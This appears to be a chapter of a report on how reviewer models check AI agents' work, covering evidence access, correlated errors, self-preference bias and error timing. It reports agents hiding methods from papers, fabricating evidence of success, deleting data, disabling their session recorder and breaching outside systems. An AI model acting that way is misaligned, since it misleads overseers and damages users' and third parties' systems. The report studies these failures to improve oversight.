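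Giving the reviewer the right source matters more than keeping the text short. Surrounding the true source with up to ten irrelevant documents lowered recall by only two to five points. Replacing it with the source for a different question was much worse. In that experiment, the reviewer made 12.4 unjustified complaints per correct answer with no source, 7.5 with the true source, and 20.9 with the wrong one.

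To check Cedar's price, then, a reviewer needs only one line of the current price list, but somebody has to find that line. If the agent selects the excerpts, it will take them from last year's list, and the reviewer will confirm the old price.

Many teams already have a correct reference answer for each test task and might give the reviewer that instead. On news summaries, a reference made the reviewer less accurate. With the article alone, its balanced accuracy was 0.769, but when the researchers added a good human-written summary, balanced accuracy fell to 0.618 and false alarms rose from 31% to 70%. A good summary leaves out most of the article, and the reviewer apparently treated correct sentences as errors because the reference did not mention them. The reference helped on questions with a single correct answer, where a reviewer that had it scored 0.919, compared with 0.852 for one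 that had the source. By the same logic, the account number on file is an excellent standard for the payment, but an expert's report on the three suppliers would be a poor standard for the agent's recommendation, since two good reports can stress different things.

### Abridged runs

The evidence for judging an agent's work includes the steps it took, but reviewers often receive a shortened record of them. *Do Verifier Judgments Survive Abstraction?* tested the effect of this shortening on seven reviewer models, using recorded runs from four benchmarks. The researchers shortened the runs by merging several operations into one larger action, hiding a sub-agent's work behind the result it returned, or removing the earlier history. Of the verdicts that had been correct on the original record, 31.0% became wrong or unusable when operations were merged, 30.9% when sub-agents' work was hidden,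 and 20.3% when earlier history was removed.

Whether a verdict becomes wrong or unusable matters, because a reviewer that declines to decide at least alerts the user that something is missing. When reviewers gave a direct verdict on runs with merged operations, 15.8% of the previously correct verdicts became wrong and 0.7% became unusable. When they first had to identify the evidence and decide whether it was sufficient, 10.6% became wrong and 24.0% became unusable. The second method lost more correct verdicts in total, but fewer of them became wrong.

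Restoring the hidden parts recovered 85.5% of the lost verdicts. Missing evidence may not have caused all of those losses, because verdicts also vary from one attempt to the next. In a smaller experiment, asking again with the same shortened record recovered 23% to 33% of the lost verdicts. Adding the names of the actions and tools, without their contents, recovered 34% to 54%, and the full record recovered 74% to 83%. Missing evidence seems to explain most of the loss.

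The owner's agent might well have given the price lists to a sub-agent. The reviewer would then see only a finished table, without the words "per bundle of twelve".

### Research papers with and without their logs

Automated research systems produce both a paper and a record of how they arrived at it, so the two can be compared. In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) examined two systems that plan experiments, run them and write up the results. In one run, a system tested its method on only part of the data it was supposed to use and did not mention this in the paper. In another, it made up a synthetic dataset and left that out of the paper too, although its log described the dataset as a way to speed up training or prototyping.

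They then asked a reviewer model to detect four flaws: a poor choice of benchmark, test data leaking into training, misleading measures of success, and reporting only the experiments that turned out well. For each flaw they assembled 200 cases, half of which contained it. The reviewer was right 51.4% of the time when it saw only the paper, about as good as guessing, and 74.0% of the time when it also saw the logs and code. The share of flawed cases it caught rose from 47% to 78%, and the share of unflawed cases it wrongly flagged fell from 44% to 30%.

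By the acceptance formula, a clean verdict based on the paper alone multiplies the odds that the flaw is absent by about 1.05. With the logs and code, the factor is 3.2. If half of all papers have the flaw, a paper that passes has a 51% chance of being free of it in the first case and a 76% chance in the second. Even 76% is far too low to accept a paper without further checks. The reviewer was Gemini 2.5 Flash, a 2025 model, and a current one might do better. But the researchers had planted some of the flaws in the code and logs, so there was always something to find.

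*FARS* (Tang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes an automated system that wrote 166 papers. Volunteer human experts reviewed 140 of them, with access to the code, logs and raw results behind each paper. In 282 reviews, they recorded integrity violations in 39 papers, and 21 of the reviews described fabricated results. Tang and colleagues argue that reviewers who read only the text would have missed the most serious cases. That is plausible for fabricated results, but the study had no comparison group of reviewers who received only the papers. Some of the recorded problems, such as numbers that differ between the abstract and the tables, are visible to any careful reader.

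Access to code helps in reviewing papers by human authors too. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), scientists assessed AI-written reviews of papers from the Nature family of journals, and several praised the AI reviewers for finding discrepancies in the code. One of these reviews pointed out that a program might not detect a certain kind of genetic data the way the paper described.

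### Giving the reviewer the whole log

Giving the final reviewer the complete log would help a lot with the owner's task, but a log records only what the agent did and saw, so it can't contain evidence the agent overlooked. The reviewer could compare the table with Birch's quote, which includes the words "per bundle of twelve", and could see that Alder's "new" account number came from a sentence in one of the documents and not from an earlier invoice. But the log would not contain Cedar's current prices, because the agent never opened that file. At best, the reviewer would notice last year's date on the file the agent did open and check the folder.

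The log itself can also be wrong. Dong (2026), in *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit*, gave each of a set of correct scientific programs a run log, a results file and a short report, then planted errors in these documents. A checking program that traced every number back to its source caught all 49 cases in which the documents disagreed, but none of the 25 in which Dong had written the same wrong value into all three. A reviewer model flagged 23 of those 25, usually by working out the result from the code. In one case it calculated a value of 1 where the report had 1,000. Two of the 23 objections rested on faulty calculations, and all the scientific programs and results were small. Dong therefore considers the model a useful second check but not a replacement for running the code.

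Recalculating a result can also lead to a false accusation. *Author-in-the-loop Agentic Reproducibility Auditing for a Machine Learning Conference* (2026) describes a project whose organizers had to withdraw a claim that a published result was wrong, because their reproduction had compared running times in different units.

It also matters who writes the log, because a log written by the agent is just a longer report from the agent. Tang and colleagues note that when an agent controls both the work and the account of it, departures from the plan are hard to detect afterwards. In their system, a separate program assigns the experiments one at a time, records progress and checks that the outputs are complete.

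Reviewers miss problems even when the records are good. *ReproBridge* (2026) had two AI auditors, Codex and Claude, inspect the evidence behind experimental results whose numbers matched the expected values. Their recall was 79.5% and 61.5%, measured against the joint judgement of two human reviewers. Longer records can make review less reliable. In *The Oversight Gap*, two of seven monitors that were nearly perfect on short records were barely better than chance on long ones, even though the long records contained the deciding evidence.

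A log also contains the agent's own explanations, which may sway the reviewer. Attempts to reproduce published research provide some evidence of this. *Author-in-the-loop Agentic Reproducibility Auditing for a Machine Learning Conference* reports that, in an earlier benchmark, giving agents the original paper modestly improved their accuracy, but they sometimes copied its numbers when missing material kept them from reproducing the result. Removing the agent's explanations from a log might reduce this risk, but it could also remove the only indication of why the agent chose last year's price list. A full log also exposes the reviewer to any instructions an outsider has planted in the documents.

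A more promising arrangement is to let the reviewer open the original sources itself, using the log as a guide. For each price in the table, it could find the file the agent used, check whether the folder holds a newer one, and read the relevant line. This only works if the reviewer realizes it needs to look. In *Do Verifier Judgments Survive Abstraction?*, some reviewers could request the hidden parts of a run whenever they thought the evidence was insufficient. When operations had been merged, they still lost 25.0% of the correct verdicts they had reached with the original record.

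## Errors that the worker and the reviewer share

A reviewer that opens the right document can still misread it in the same way the agent did. Suppose Alder's price list offers "10% off over 500 boxes", and Alder means that only the boxes after the 500th are cheaper. The agent applies the discount to the whole order. A reviewer model that reads the same line may make the same assumption, calculate the same wrong total and approve it.

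The risk depends on whether the two models have *correlated errors*, meaning they fail on the same cases more often than they would by chance. Software engineers studied this problem in human programmers long before language models existed.

### Independent programs that fail together

One way to make critical software safer is to have several teams write the same program separately and take a vote among their outputs. If the versions fail independently, two of them will rarely fail on the same input. Knight and Leveson tested that assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Students at two universities, told not to discuss the work with each other, wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. Every version passed 200 acceptance tests and then gave the right output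 on more than 99% of a million random inputs. But two or more versions failed together on 1,255 inputs, about ten times as many as independent failures would have produced, and eight versions failed together on two of those inputs.

Three points lie on a straight line if the angle they form is either 0 or 180 degrees, and some of the programmers made the same mistake of forgetting one of the two cases. Knight and Leveson did not blame the specification, which an earlier project had tested. They also warned that a single problem was not enough to draw conclusions about all software.

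In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with 23 models in five agent systems, writing in three programming languages. Of the resulting programs, 48 passed the acceptance tests. Two or more of these failed together on 429 of a million inputs, compared with the 115 expected if they failed independently. The most common mistake was again geometric. The program must decide whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, and many versions calculated the circle that passes through all three. If the points form a long, flat triangle, a smaller circle also contains them. Even among pairs of faulty programs written in different languages, 81 of 146 failed on exactly the same inputs.

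Voting still helped, since a single program failed on 387 inputs on average and a majority vote of three failed on 131. Much of this gain came from outvoting one very bad program, which failed 10,469 times on its own. The worst groups of three failed 419 times, and at least one group in twenty did this badly, because a majority vote can't correct a mistake that two of the three programs share.

### Models that choose the same wrong answer

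*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined shared mistakes in the answers of more than 350 models. On one leaderboard, with 71 models and 14,042 multiple-choice questions, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. Random choice among the wrong options would give 33%. On another leaderboard, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, the figure was 42%, against 13% by chance. Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. Some of this agreement may come from mistakes in the answer keys, where both models gave the right answer and were marked wrong.

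Kim and colleagues then used one model's answers to mark those of the other models. Such a judge accepts a wrong answer whenever it would have given the same one. Its miss rate, m in the acceptance formula, is the chance that it also gets the question wrong, multiplied by the chance that it then picks the same wrong option. If a judge gets half of the agent's failed questions wrong and picks the agent's wrong option on 60% of those, m is 30%. It would be 17% if the judge chose at random among three wrong options. The judges overrated models weaker than themselves, especially models from the same company. They underrated stronger models because they marked correct answers as wrong on questions they could not answer.

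A reviewer usually sees more than a chosen option, and the agent's explanation may change its mind. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, came closer to that situation. Nine judges decided without an answer key whether other models' free-text answers were correct. The researchers compared the verdicts with a measure of how alike two models are:

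similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

The expected agreement is what two independent models with the same accuracies would reach. Without this correction, two models that are right 90% of the time would look alike because both are usually right. All nine judges gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, rated a small model from its own family as 71% correct and Llama-3.1-70B as 67% correct. On a multiple-choice version of the questions, the small model had scored 41% and Llama 51%.

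Goel and colleagues also compared 130 models and found, as Kim and colleagues did, that more capable models make more similar mistakes. Stronger models make fewer mistakes, so two of them may still share fewer errors in total. But when a strong agent does make a mistake, a strong reviewer is more likely to make the same one. These results are correlations from multiple-choice tests, and Goel and colleagues point out that nobody has yet shown what happens when a model becomes less similar to others without becoming less capable.

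### Nine judges that count as two

Some teams use a panel of models in the hope that their different errors will cancel out. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) describes a panel of nine models from seven developers. The models read pairs of sentences and decided whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. The majority view of 100 people counted as the correct answer.

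The average of several independent votes varies less by chance than a single vote. Correlation reduces this benefit. If k judges' errors have an average correlation of r, the average of their votes varies as much as that of a smaller number of independent judges:

effective number of judges = k / [1 + (k − 1)r]

Kohli measured an average correlation of 0.391 between judges, so nine judges are equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones (9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391)). At the same correlation, three judges count as 1.7 and five as 1.95, and adding more judges can never raise the total above about 2.6 (1 / 0.391).

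All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items. Independent judges with the same error rates would all be wrong on less than one item, on average. Even unanimous answers were sometimes wrong (29 of 319). The majority vote was right 72.0% of the time and the best single judge 71.8%. On two related datasets, the best judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points, but a team needs some correct answers already to identify the best judge.

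Choosing judges from different developers did not solve the problem. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were the most strongly correlated pair, at 0.60. When Kohli kept only the best judge from each developer, the effective number of judges fell to 1.9. Asking all nine judges to reason step by step had a similar effect.

The 5.1% depends on the task. Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagree, so a "wrong" judge sometimes sided with a large minority. But on 179 items where at least 80% of the people agreed, the nine judges were still equivalent to only 2.7 independent ones, so ambiguity doesn't explain all of the correlation. The correlation may differ when models review code or long reports.

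Asking the same reviewer several times helps less if it tends to miss the same errors each time. If a reviewer misses 20% of errors, only 0.8% get past three reviews when the misses are independent, but 20% get past any number of reviews when it always misses the same ones. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026) proposes having the reviewer check each of the agent's known errors twice and measuring how strongly the two verdicts are related. If the reviewer mostly accepts the same errors again, the money is better spent on a different model, different evidence or a tool than on more reviews.

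A verifier's errors can also be correlated across retries of the agent's work. *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?* (2026) found that a verifier's errors on eight attempts at the same problem had a correlation of 0.53, which makes the eight equivalent to 1.7 independent samples. The verifier may therefore accept a second wrong attempt for the same reason it accepted the first.

### Judges that favour their own answers

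The reviewer most similar to an agent is another copy of the same model. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, had eight models from four developers, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, answer 620 questions from practising doctors. Each model then ranked all eight answers to each question without being told which model wrote which. For each answer, the researchers compared the rank given by the model that wrote it with the average rank from the other seven. All eight models judged the same text, so an answer's quality could not be mistaken for bias in the model that wrote it.

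All eight models favoured their own answers, by 1.22 places on average. The preference appeared with and without a list of grading criteria. It weakened slightly when the researchers named the author of each answer, so deliberate loyalty is an unlikely explanation. A model may write and judge by the same idea of a good answer. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) adds that the preference was stronger for outputs the judge identified as its own, most clearly in programming.

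A judge can rank an answer higher without overlooking its mistakes. *Verification Mirage* (2026) tested more directly whether verifiers overlook mistakes, using only answers to questions about medical images that were known to be wrong. It reports that verifiers accepted their own wrong answers more readily than other models' wrong answers, after adjusting for how lenient each verifier was and how convincing each model's errors were. The verifiers did not know who had written the answers.

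A team that measures a reviewer's miss rate on another model's mistakes may therefore underestimate the rate for its own agent. Kim and colleagues recommend measuring this rate separately for each pair of worker and reviewer.

### A fresh context

A team can make a reviewer more independent of the agent by giving the reviewer a fresh context, a different model, different evidence or a different method. A fresh context is the easiest to arrange. The same model reviews the work in a new session, without seeing the conversation that produced it.

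The best evidence for reviewing work in a new conversation comes from *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026), which tested ten models on coding and computer-use tasks. Models rated an action either in a follow-up turn of the conversation where they had taken it, or in a new conversation where the user presented it. For bug fixes, models rated a correct patch above a wrong one in 99% of comparisons in a new conversation, 92% when rating their own earlier turn, and 89% when writing and rating the patch in the same turn. Rating their own work raised the scores of wrong patches more than those of correct ones. In one test, a model reviewing its own turn was five times as likely to approve code that followed an injected instruction.

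Telling the model that it had written the code made little difference, and longer reasoning did not reliably remove the bias. The bias was much weaker for actions by other models or people. A developer who tests a reviewer on a fixed set of examples may therefore miss the bias.

*Self-Correction Bench* (2025) found that models often left an error in their own output uncorrected but fixed the same error when it came from a user. Adding a word such as "But" or "However" after the error prompted some of the missing corrections, so in those cases the model was able to find the error but had not checked for it.

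A fresh session can't help if the model would make the same mistake when starting over. This may be why the results are weaker when a reviewer has to find errors rather than just rate an action. In *Cross-Context Review* (2026), Song Tae-Eun originally reported that a fresh session found planted errors better than self-review in the old session. After a check of the records led to the removal of one run, the difference in F1 was 1.5 percentage points (28.6% against 27.1%) and not statistically significant. The two kinds of review also found largely the same errors. However, the fresh reviewer did not see the original request, so the comparison changed both the session and the information available to the reviewer.

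### A different model

In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) had 37 models check their own answers, answers from other models in the same family and answers from other families. The nine sets of problems ranged from Sudoku to science questions. The main measure was the gain from checking, defined as the share of accepted answers that were correct minus the share of all answers that were correct. This gain was largest across families, smaller within a family and smallest when a model checked itself. The more a verifier's solutions resembled the solver's, the more often it accepted wrong answers. Stronger models also tended to be more lenient towards their own family.

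Having the same model verify an answer added little, even though the verifier saw only the problem and the proposed answer. One reason may be that some of the models had already checked their work. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of the answers from the Qwen3 family. The gain from verifying across families may also come partly from differences in ability, because a strong model's "other families" include many weaker solvers, whose answers leave more room for improvement.

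The same difficulty affects the most direct test of whether a second model helps an agent's reviewer. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) used 30 pieces of work by Claude Opus 4.6 (Python code, technical tutorials and presentation scripts), with five errors planted in each. Claude and three outside models reviewed them in 900 sessions under ten conditions.

One fresh review by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 together found 85 of 150 errors (56.7%), while two fresh reviews by Claude found 64 (42.7%). But two reviews by GPT-5.4 did almost as well as the mixed pair. On the 29 pieces with complete data, they found 76 of 145 errors and the mixed pair found 82, a difference of 4.1 points that was not statistically significant. The experiment can't show whether GPT-5.4 helped because it was different from Claude or because it was better at finding these errors. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a weaker outside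 model, scored no higher alone than Claude did when reviewing its own work.

Claude and GPT-5.4 missed the same 65 errors. If their misses had been independent, they would have shared about 54. A later section covers how this overlap affects how often two checks both miss an error.

Several problems make the results less secure, despite the large number of sessions. Song excluded one run of 30 self-reviews because its records might not have been the model's unedited output, and 14 outside reviews because the calls had failed. The remaining records of Claude's reviews can't be checked against its raw output. A program matched complaints to planted errors, partly by comparing their words with a Korean description. Many of Claude's reviews were in English, so the program may have undercounted the errors Claude found. The 56.7% also came from one of the better pairs of runs. Across all three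 runs, mixed pairs found 44.7% to 56.7% of the errors, and pairs of Claude reviews found 30.0% to 42.7%.

Outside models also make their own mistakes. In about 7% of their unmatched complaints, the reviewer apparently objected that a tool or feature of Claude's did not exist. Claude did better on code, and the outside models did better on the tutorials. It makes sense for the owner to add a strong outside model as a second reviewer, but not to switch to a cheap one just because another company made it.

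### Different evidence and different methods

Using different evidence has the strongest experimental support, if that includes giving the reviewer a source it would otherwise lack. In experiments by Kumar and colleagues, adding the source helped far more than choosing a stronger model. They did not test whether a second source helps when the agent and the reviewer have both misread the first.

Evidence is mixed on whether using different methods prevents shared errors. *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (2026) had models translate descriptions of programming tasks into formal specifications. When two specifications in the same formal language were both wrong, they had the same wrong meaning in 25.2% of cases on one benchmark and 10.1% on another. When the two specifications were in different languages, these figures fell only to 21.9% and 5.7%.

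Using a different type of judge may help even less. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, studied models that return only probabilities for a fixed set of answers and write no reasoning. When one of them, Jev, was most confident and wrong, ordinary language models gave the same wrong answer 96.0% of the time, compared with the 50.3% expected if the errors were independent. More expensive language models repeated these errors too. Many of the tasks were ratings of essays and conversations, so some of the "errors" may reflect habits of the human raters that nobody had explained to the models.

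Both types of judge read the same text and gave an opinion on it. A calculation or a test can add something an opinion can't. In Dong's audit, the reviewer model caught most of the errors that the tracing program missed, usually by recalculating the result. The checker and the method both differed, so this example is encouraging but doesn't measure what a new method adds by itself.

Recalculating the owner's total would not reveal the mistake about Alder's discount, because the arithmetic is correct. A second model might read the line the same way. An old invoice from Alder for more than 500 boxes would show how it applies the discount.

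## Where errors enter a run, and what is beyond repair by the end

The agent would misread Alder's discount when it first opened the price list, perhaps on its third step. It would then correctly derive the table and the recommendation from the wrong total. By the time a reviewer saw the report, most of the work would depend on the mistake, and the agent might already have acted on it. Several research teams have examined failed runs step by step to find out when errors happen and how long they stay hidden.

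### The decisive error and the first visible sign

Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) examined 1,184 failed runs on Terminal-Bench in *Failure as a Process*. The runs came from seven models, each working in three different agent programs. They marked three points in every run. The *decisive error* is the mistake that, in hindsight, led to the failure. *Lock-in* is the point after which the agent never got back on course. The *first visible sign* is the first output, such as an error message, that reveals a problem. Claude Opus 4.6 drafted the labels, and two people then read each run and decided the final labels.

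In half of the runs, the agent had made its decisive error by step 7 and passed lock-in by about step 12, but the first visible sign appeared only around step 16. The median run lasted 27 steps, so more than half of a typical failed run came after lock-in, and the agent never recovered.

The agent often had very little time to correct itself. In 39% of the runs, lock-in came on the same step as the decisive error, and the median gap between them was one step. In 239 runs, however, the gap was more than ten steps, which is partly why the two medians are more than one step apart. Lock-in means only that the agent did not recover, so a person who stepped in later might still have saved some of these runs.

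In one of them, GPT-5 had to build a website inside a repository, a folder whose history the program Git tracks. At step 2 it ran a command to find the repository and move into it. The command failed without printing anything, and the agent assumed it had worked. By step 6 it had settled on the wrong folder, and it wrote every page of the site there without seeing an error. At step 23 it tried to save the work to the repository, and Git reported that the folder was not a repository. Printing the name of the current folder at step 3 would have exposed the mistake.

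Unchecked assumptions of this kind were the most common cause of failure, at 31%. In 58% of the runs, the agent already had the information it needed but ignored, forgot or misread it; in 33%, it lacked knowledge or skill. Another agent had to create a shared folder in a particular place and got the message "sudo: not found", which means the program for running commands as an administrator is not installed. The agent concluded that it lacked permission and created the folder in its home directory instead. It finished by checking the access rules there, which were correct even though the folder was in the wrong place.

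In the benchmark that Rahman and colleagues built from labelled runs, the first mistake on failed terminal tasks also came at a median of step 7. This is not independent confirmation, because both teams took many of their runs from the same public collection. The first mistake came later when agents failed to fix software bugs, at a median of step 14 in runs with a median length of 23 steps. An agent fixing a bug often begins by reading code, and under the benchmark's rules a step that only reads something can't count as a mistake.

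The agents in both studies were also weaker than current ones. Those in Zhao and colleagues' study passed between 19% and 45% of the tasks, depending on the model and the agent program, whereas Claude Opus 4.6 has since passed 81.8% of a later version of the benchmark. Nobody has shown that stronger agents' failures have the same timing. Zhao and colleagues also left out runs that timed out or crashed.

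### What happens after a mistake

A run can succeed despite mistakes. Of the successful runs that Zhao and colleagues examined, 71% contained at least one error from which the agent recovered. Visible error signals were about equally common in successful runs (74%) and failed ones (72%), but the agents' responses differed. Agents reacted to at least one signal in 92% of the successful runs, but only 37% of the failed runs had a reaction before lock-in. Successful recoveries took a median of 5 steps, compared with 12 for failed attempts.

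Few agents stopped once they were past the point of recovery. Zhao and colleagues sorted the failed runs by what the agent mainly did after lock-in:

| Main activity after lock-in | Share of failed runs | Median further steps | Share of all steps after lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repairing the wrong problem | 24% | 21 | 39% |
| Repeating the same approach | 15% | 17 | 29% |
| Running checks that could not change the outcome | 28% | 9 | 15% |
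| Claiming success with made-up evidence | 15% | 8 | 13% |
| Stopping almost at once | 18% | 2 | 4% |

Agents made up evidence of success in 26% of the failed runs, counting runs where this was not the main activity. In 84% of these cases, the agent began doing so at or after lock-in, so the fabrication was usually a response to failure rather than its cause. The agent's closing report is therefore most likely to be false when the work has failed, which is a problem for reviewers who rely on it. A test of the final state would catch most such claims, but Rahman and colleagues found faked success mostly in open-ended, science-style tasks, which have no automatic test.

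The study covers 2,518 runs, about three quarters of them on terminal tasks and the rest on fixing software bugs and analyzing biological data. After a first mistake, the agent failed to solve the task in 69.5% of cases. In 38.5%, it never acknowledged in its reasoning that anything had gone wrong, and it caught the mistake without a prompt from the environment in only about one run in seven.

Noticing the mistake made little difference to recovery. On software bugs, agents recovered in 76% of cases whether or not they had noticed it. On terminal tasks, they recovered in 18% of cases when they had noticed it and 16% when they had not. Rahman and colleagues attribute the gap between the two kinds of task to feedback, since a programming agent can see from a failing test that its repair has not worked, while a terminal often provides no such signal. They treat this comparison as provisional,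 and the tasks may differ in other ways, including difficulty. Because of the gap, the overall figure of 69.5% mainly describes terminal work.

Wrong steps tend to follow other wrong steps. On software bugs, a step was wrong 3.0% of the time after a correct step and 40.4% of the time after a wrong one. On terminal tasks, the figures were 5.3% and 58.1%. Part of the difference probably comes from hard tasks and weak models, which produce many wrong steps even when one error doesn't cause the next, so it doesn't measure how strongly errors cause further errors. But judge models also classified a larger share of mistakes as inherited from earlier ones as runs went on. Fresh mistakes fell from 58% of the total in the first third of a run to 39% in the last third.

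A series of wrong steps was still usually short. If 40.4% of wrong steps are followed by another, the average series lasts 1 / (1 − 0.404), or about 1.7 steps. On terminal tasks it lasts about 2.4. The agent then returns to steps that are reasonable given what it knows, but from a faulty starting point. In the website example, the agent was right to write the pages but put them in the wrong folder.

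This helps explain why annotators labelled the last step correct in about 84% of the failed software and terminal runs. The figure is less remarkable given that they labelled about nine in ten of all steps correct. Still, a reviewer who looks only at how a run ended will learn little about whether it succeeded. A later section covers how well reviewer models find the mistake when they read the whole record.

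In about 43% of the failed runs, Rahman and colleagues' annotators could not identify a single step where things went wrong, because the failure built up gradually. Zhao and colleagues marked a decisive error in every failed run, so some of the errors they marked may just be the most plausible choice among several weak decisions. The timings are more certain for runs with one clear error, such as the website. In another 343 runs, the agent made an identifiable first mistake but still solved the task, so a check that stopped every run at its first mistake would have interrupted those too.

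### Evidence that nobody used

The owner's agent probably listed the folder before opening Cedar's old price list. If so, the name of the current list was in its log from the start. Wang and colleagues looked for this kind of unused evidence in 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems, most of them on questions that require research.

Errors began early here too, at a median of 18% of the way through the run. In 68 of the 95 runs (72%), the log contained evidence contradicting the error before the failure occurred. In 88% of those runs, no agent acted on it. In 41 runs, an agent had the evidence in its input but didn't mention it. In 19 others, an agent acknowledged the evidence but carried on. One agent whose job was to verify a list of gyms noted that the distances were "simulated" and still reported the gyms as verified.

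In 29 runs an agent, a tool or a verifier flagged a problem, but none of the responses completely removed the error. Typically the agents made a new plan that changed the next action but kept the belief that had led to the failed one, so the same problem returned in another form.

The AI model Claude produced these annotations by reading each run and filling in a record according to a written protocol. People have not yet checked a sample of the records. For 88 runs, the researchers could compare the step where Claude saw the error begin with the step that human annotators had earlier called decisive. The two were at most one step apart in 59% of them. Where they differed, Claude usually chose the earlier step, as expected, because its task was to find where the error originated. This comparison supports the findings about timing more than those about evidence.

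The sample also contains only failures. Evidence against a belief is easier to recognize when you know the belief was wrong, and Wang and colleagues did not count how often the logs of successful runs contain apparent evidence against a correct belief. The study therefore doesn't show how many false alarms a reviewer would raise by acting on every apparent contradiction.

With those reservations, the result adds to the earlier findings about logs. A complete log often contains the facts a final reviewer needs to reject the work, but it may not contain what someone needs to repair the work. Claude judged that returning the agents to their state just before the error would have been enough to fix 35 of the 95 runs. In 56, the fault lay in the plan, the instructions or the rule for when to stop, and the agents would have repeated it. In ten runs, for example, the agent in charge gave its team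 a garbled or different task, so the others never saw the real question. A reviewer given the same brief would judge the answer against the wrong question. These figures are estimates from reading the logs, because the researchers did not rerun the agents.

A run's final answer may not come from an agent. In 26 of 58 runs of one system, the model provider's content filter stopped the coordinating agent partway through, and in 25 of those, the surrounding software then printed a "final answer" that none of the agents had written. A simple text search of the original logs found the crashes, so this finding does not depend on Claude's judgement. The human annotators had blamed a different agent for most of these failures.

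None of the 95 runs changed a shared or outside system, so they can't show how much harm an early error does when an agent has access to a bank account or other people's data.

### Harm inside runs that pass

Rahman and colleagues used a judge model to look for unsafe actions in all their runs, including those that passed. It flagged 65, including 19 overwritten files, 17 data deletions and 13 cases of database damage. By the model's assessment, the task required none of these actions, and 75% were irreversible. The agent acknowledged a risk in only 3% of cases.

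Many of the agents cleared files or freed up other resources to keep a long run going, like the one that deleted the only copy of an experiment when its disk was full. One agent removed the packages installed in its own environment. Another shut down the process that was recording its session, so a reviewer can't examine anything it did afterward, and the benchmark still scored the task as solved.

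Human annotators had labelled 54% of the unsafe actions as correct steps. They had judged whether a step could lead to a solution, and deleting a large folder can be a good way to free disk space. So even a verifier that checked every step for correctness could approve harmful actions unless it separately checked what else each action affected.

Such cases were rare among the runs that passed. Depending on which of two judge models is used, between 3 and 14 of roughly 1,150 solved runs (0.3% to 1.2%) contained an irreversible, destructive action. If the same rate held for a company that accepted a thousand runs a week, it would accept between 3 and 12 such runs weekly. The company's actual rate could be lower, because agents in test environments may have broader permissions than a careful company would grant, or higher, because its servers hold far more that an agent could destroy.

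### What a rejection leaves in place

Rejecting a run keeps people from using its output, which is enough if the run has changed nothing else. The misplaced website wasted some computing time, but the user could delete it and start again. A rejection at the end comes too late to avoid the steps the agent took after lock-in, and it can't reverse anything the agent did outside its own workspace.

According to Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*, PocketOS founder Jeremy Crane said that a coding agent running Claude Opus 4.6 deleted the company's main database and backups in April 2026 with a single call to its cloud provider. The startup, which makes software for car rental businesses, had its service down for 30 hours. According to The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database in 9 seconds”*, the agent had run into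 a mismatch in login credentials and tried to fix it by deleting the storage volume, using an access token that nobody at the company had realized would allow this.

PocketOS eventually got its data back, but a reviewer at the end of the run could only have confirmed that the database was gone. The data came back from a copy that the agent's call had not destroyed, or by some other means, and neither depends on the quality of the review. The Verge also advises caution about the details of the incident, some of which come from the chatbot's own account. A television production seems to have been less fortunate. In October 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release* described the loss of months of work after an agent with access to the production server wiped the finished season.

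Backups don't help when an agent has gained access to something it should not have seen. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into parts of the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI dates the break-in to between 11 and 13 July. Its staff noticed suspicious activity on 19 July, and the next day they informed Hugging Face and began containing the incident. They also asked the company to replace login credentials found during the investigation. Replacing credentials prevents further access but cannot undo the access the agents already had.

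The June incident in Australia, described earlier, took longer to discover. It happened during internal training and evaluation, according to OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026). Gibson (2026) reports in *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* that OpenAI found out in August and told the Australian authorities in September, through a general email address. Smalley and Greig (2026) report in *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization* that the agents did not reach any individual's medical records. If they had, the patients would have gone almost three months without a warning.

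In the cardboard box example, a careful reviewer might find every error at the end, but the owner might not be able to repair them all. The agent can redo the report from the folder. The owner may recover the €4,800 if her bank can still reach the money, but that depends on other people. If the agent forwarded Birch's quote to Cedar, nobody can make it confidential again.

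## How well reviewer models find errors in a complete run

A reviewer can reject the owner's report just by noticing that something is wrong with it, but repairing it without starting over also requires finding the step where it went wrong. That step can be hard to identify because the signs of a mistake often appear long after it was made. If the table lists Birch's boxes at twelve times the price of the others, a reviewer can reject it at once, but the wrong figure could come from Birch's quote, the agent's reading of it or a later calculation.

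A verdict on the whole run is enough to accept or reject it, choose among several attempts, or reward a model in training. Knowing which step went wrong helps a developer fix the agent and may let the agent resume from just before the mistake. It also gives a person something specific to check, whereas someone given only a verdict must either trust it or investigate from scratch.

### Six judges on the same runs

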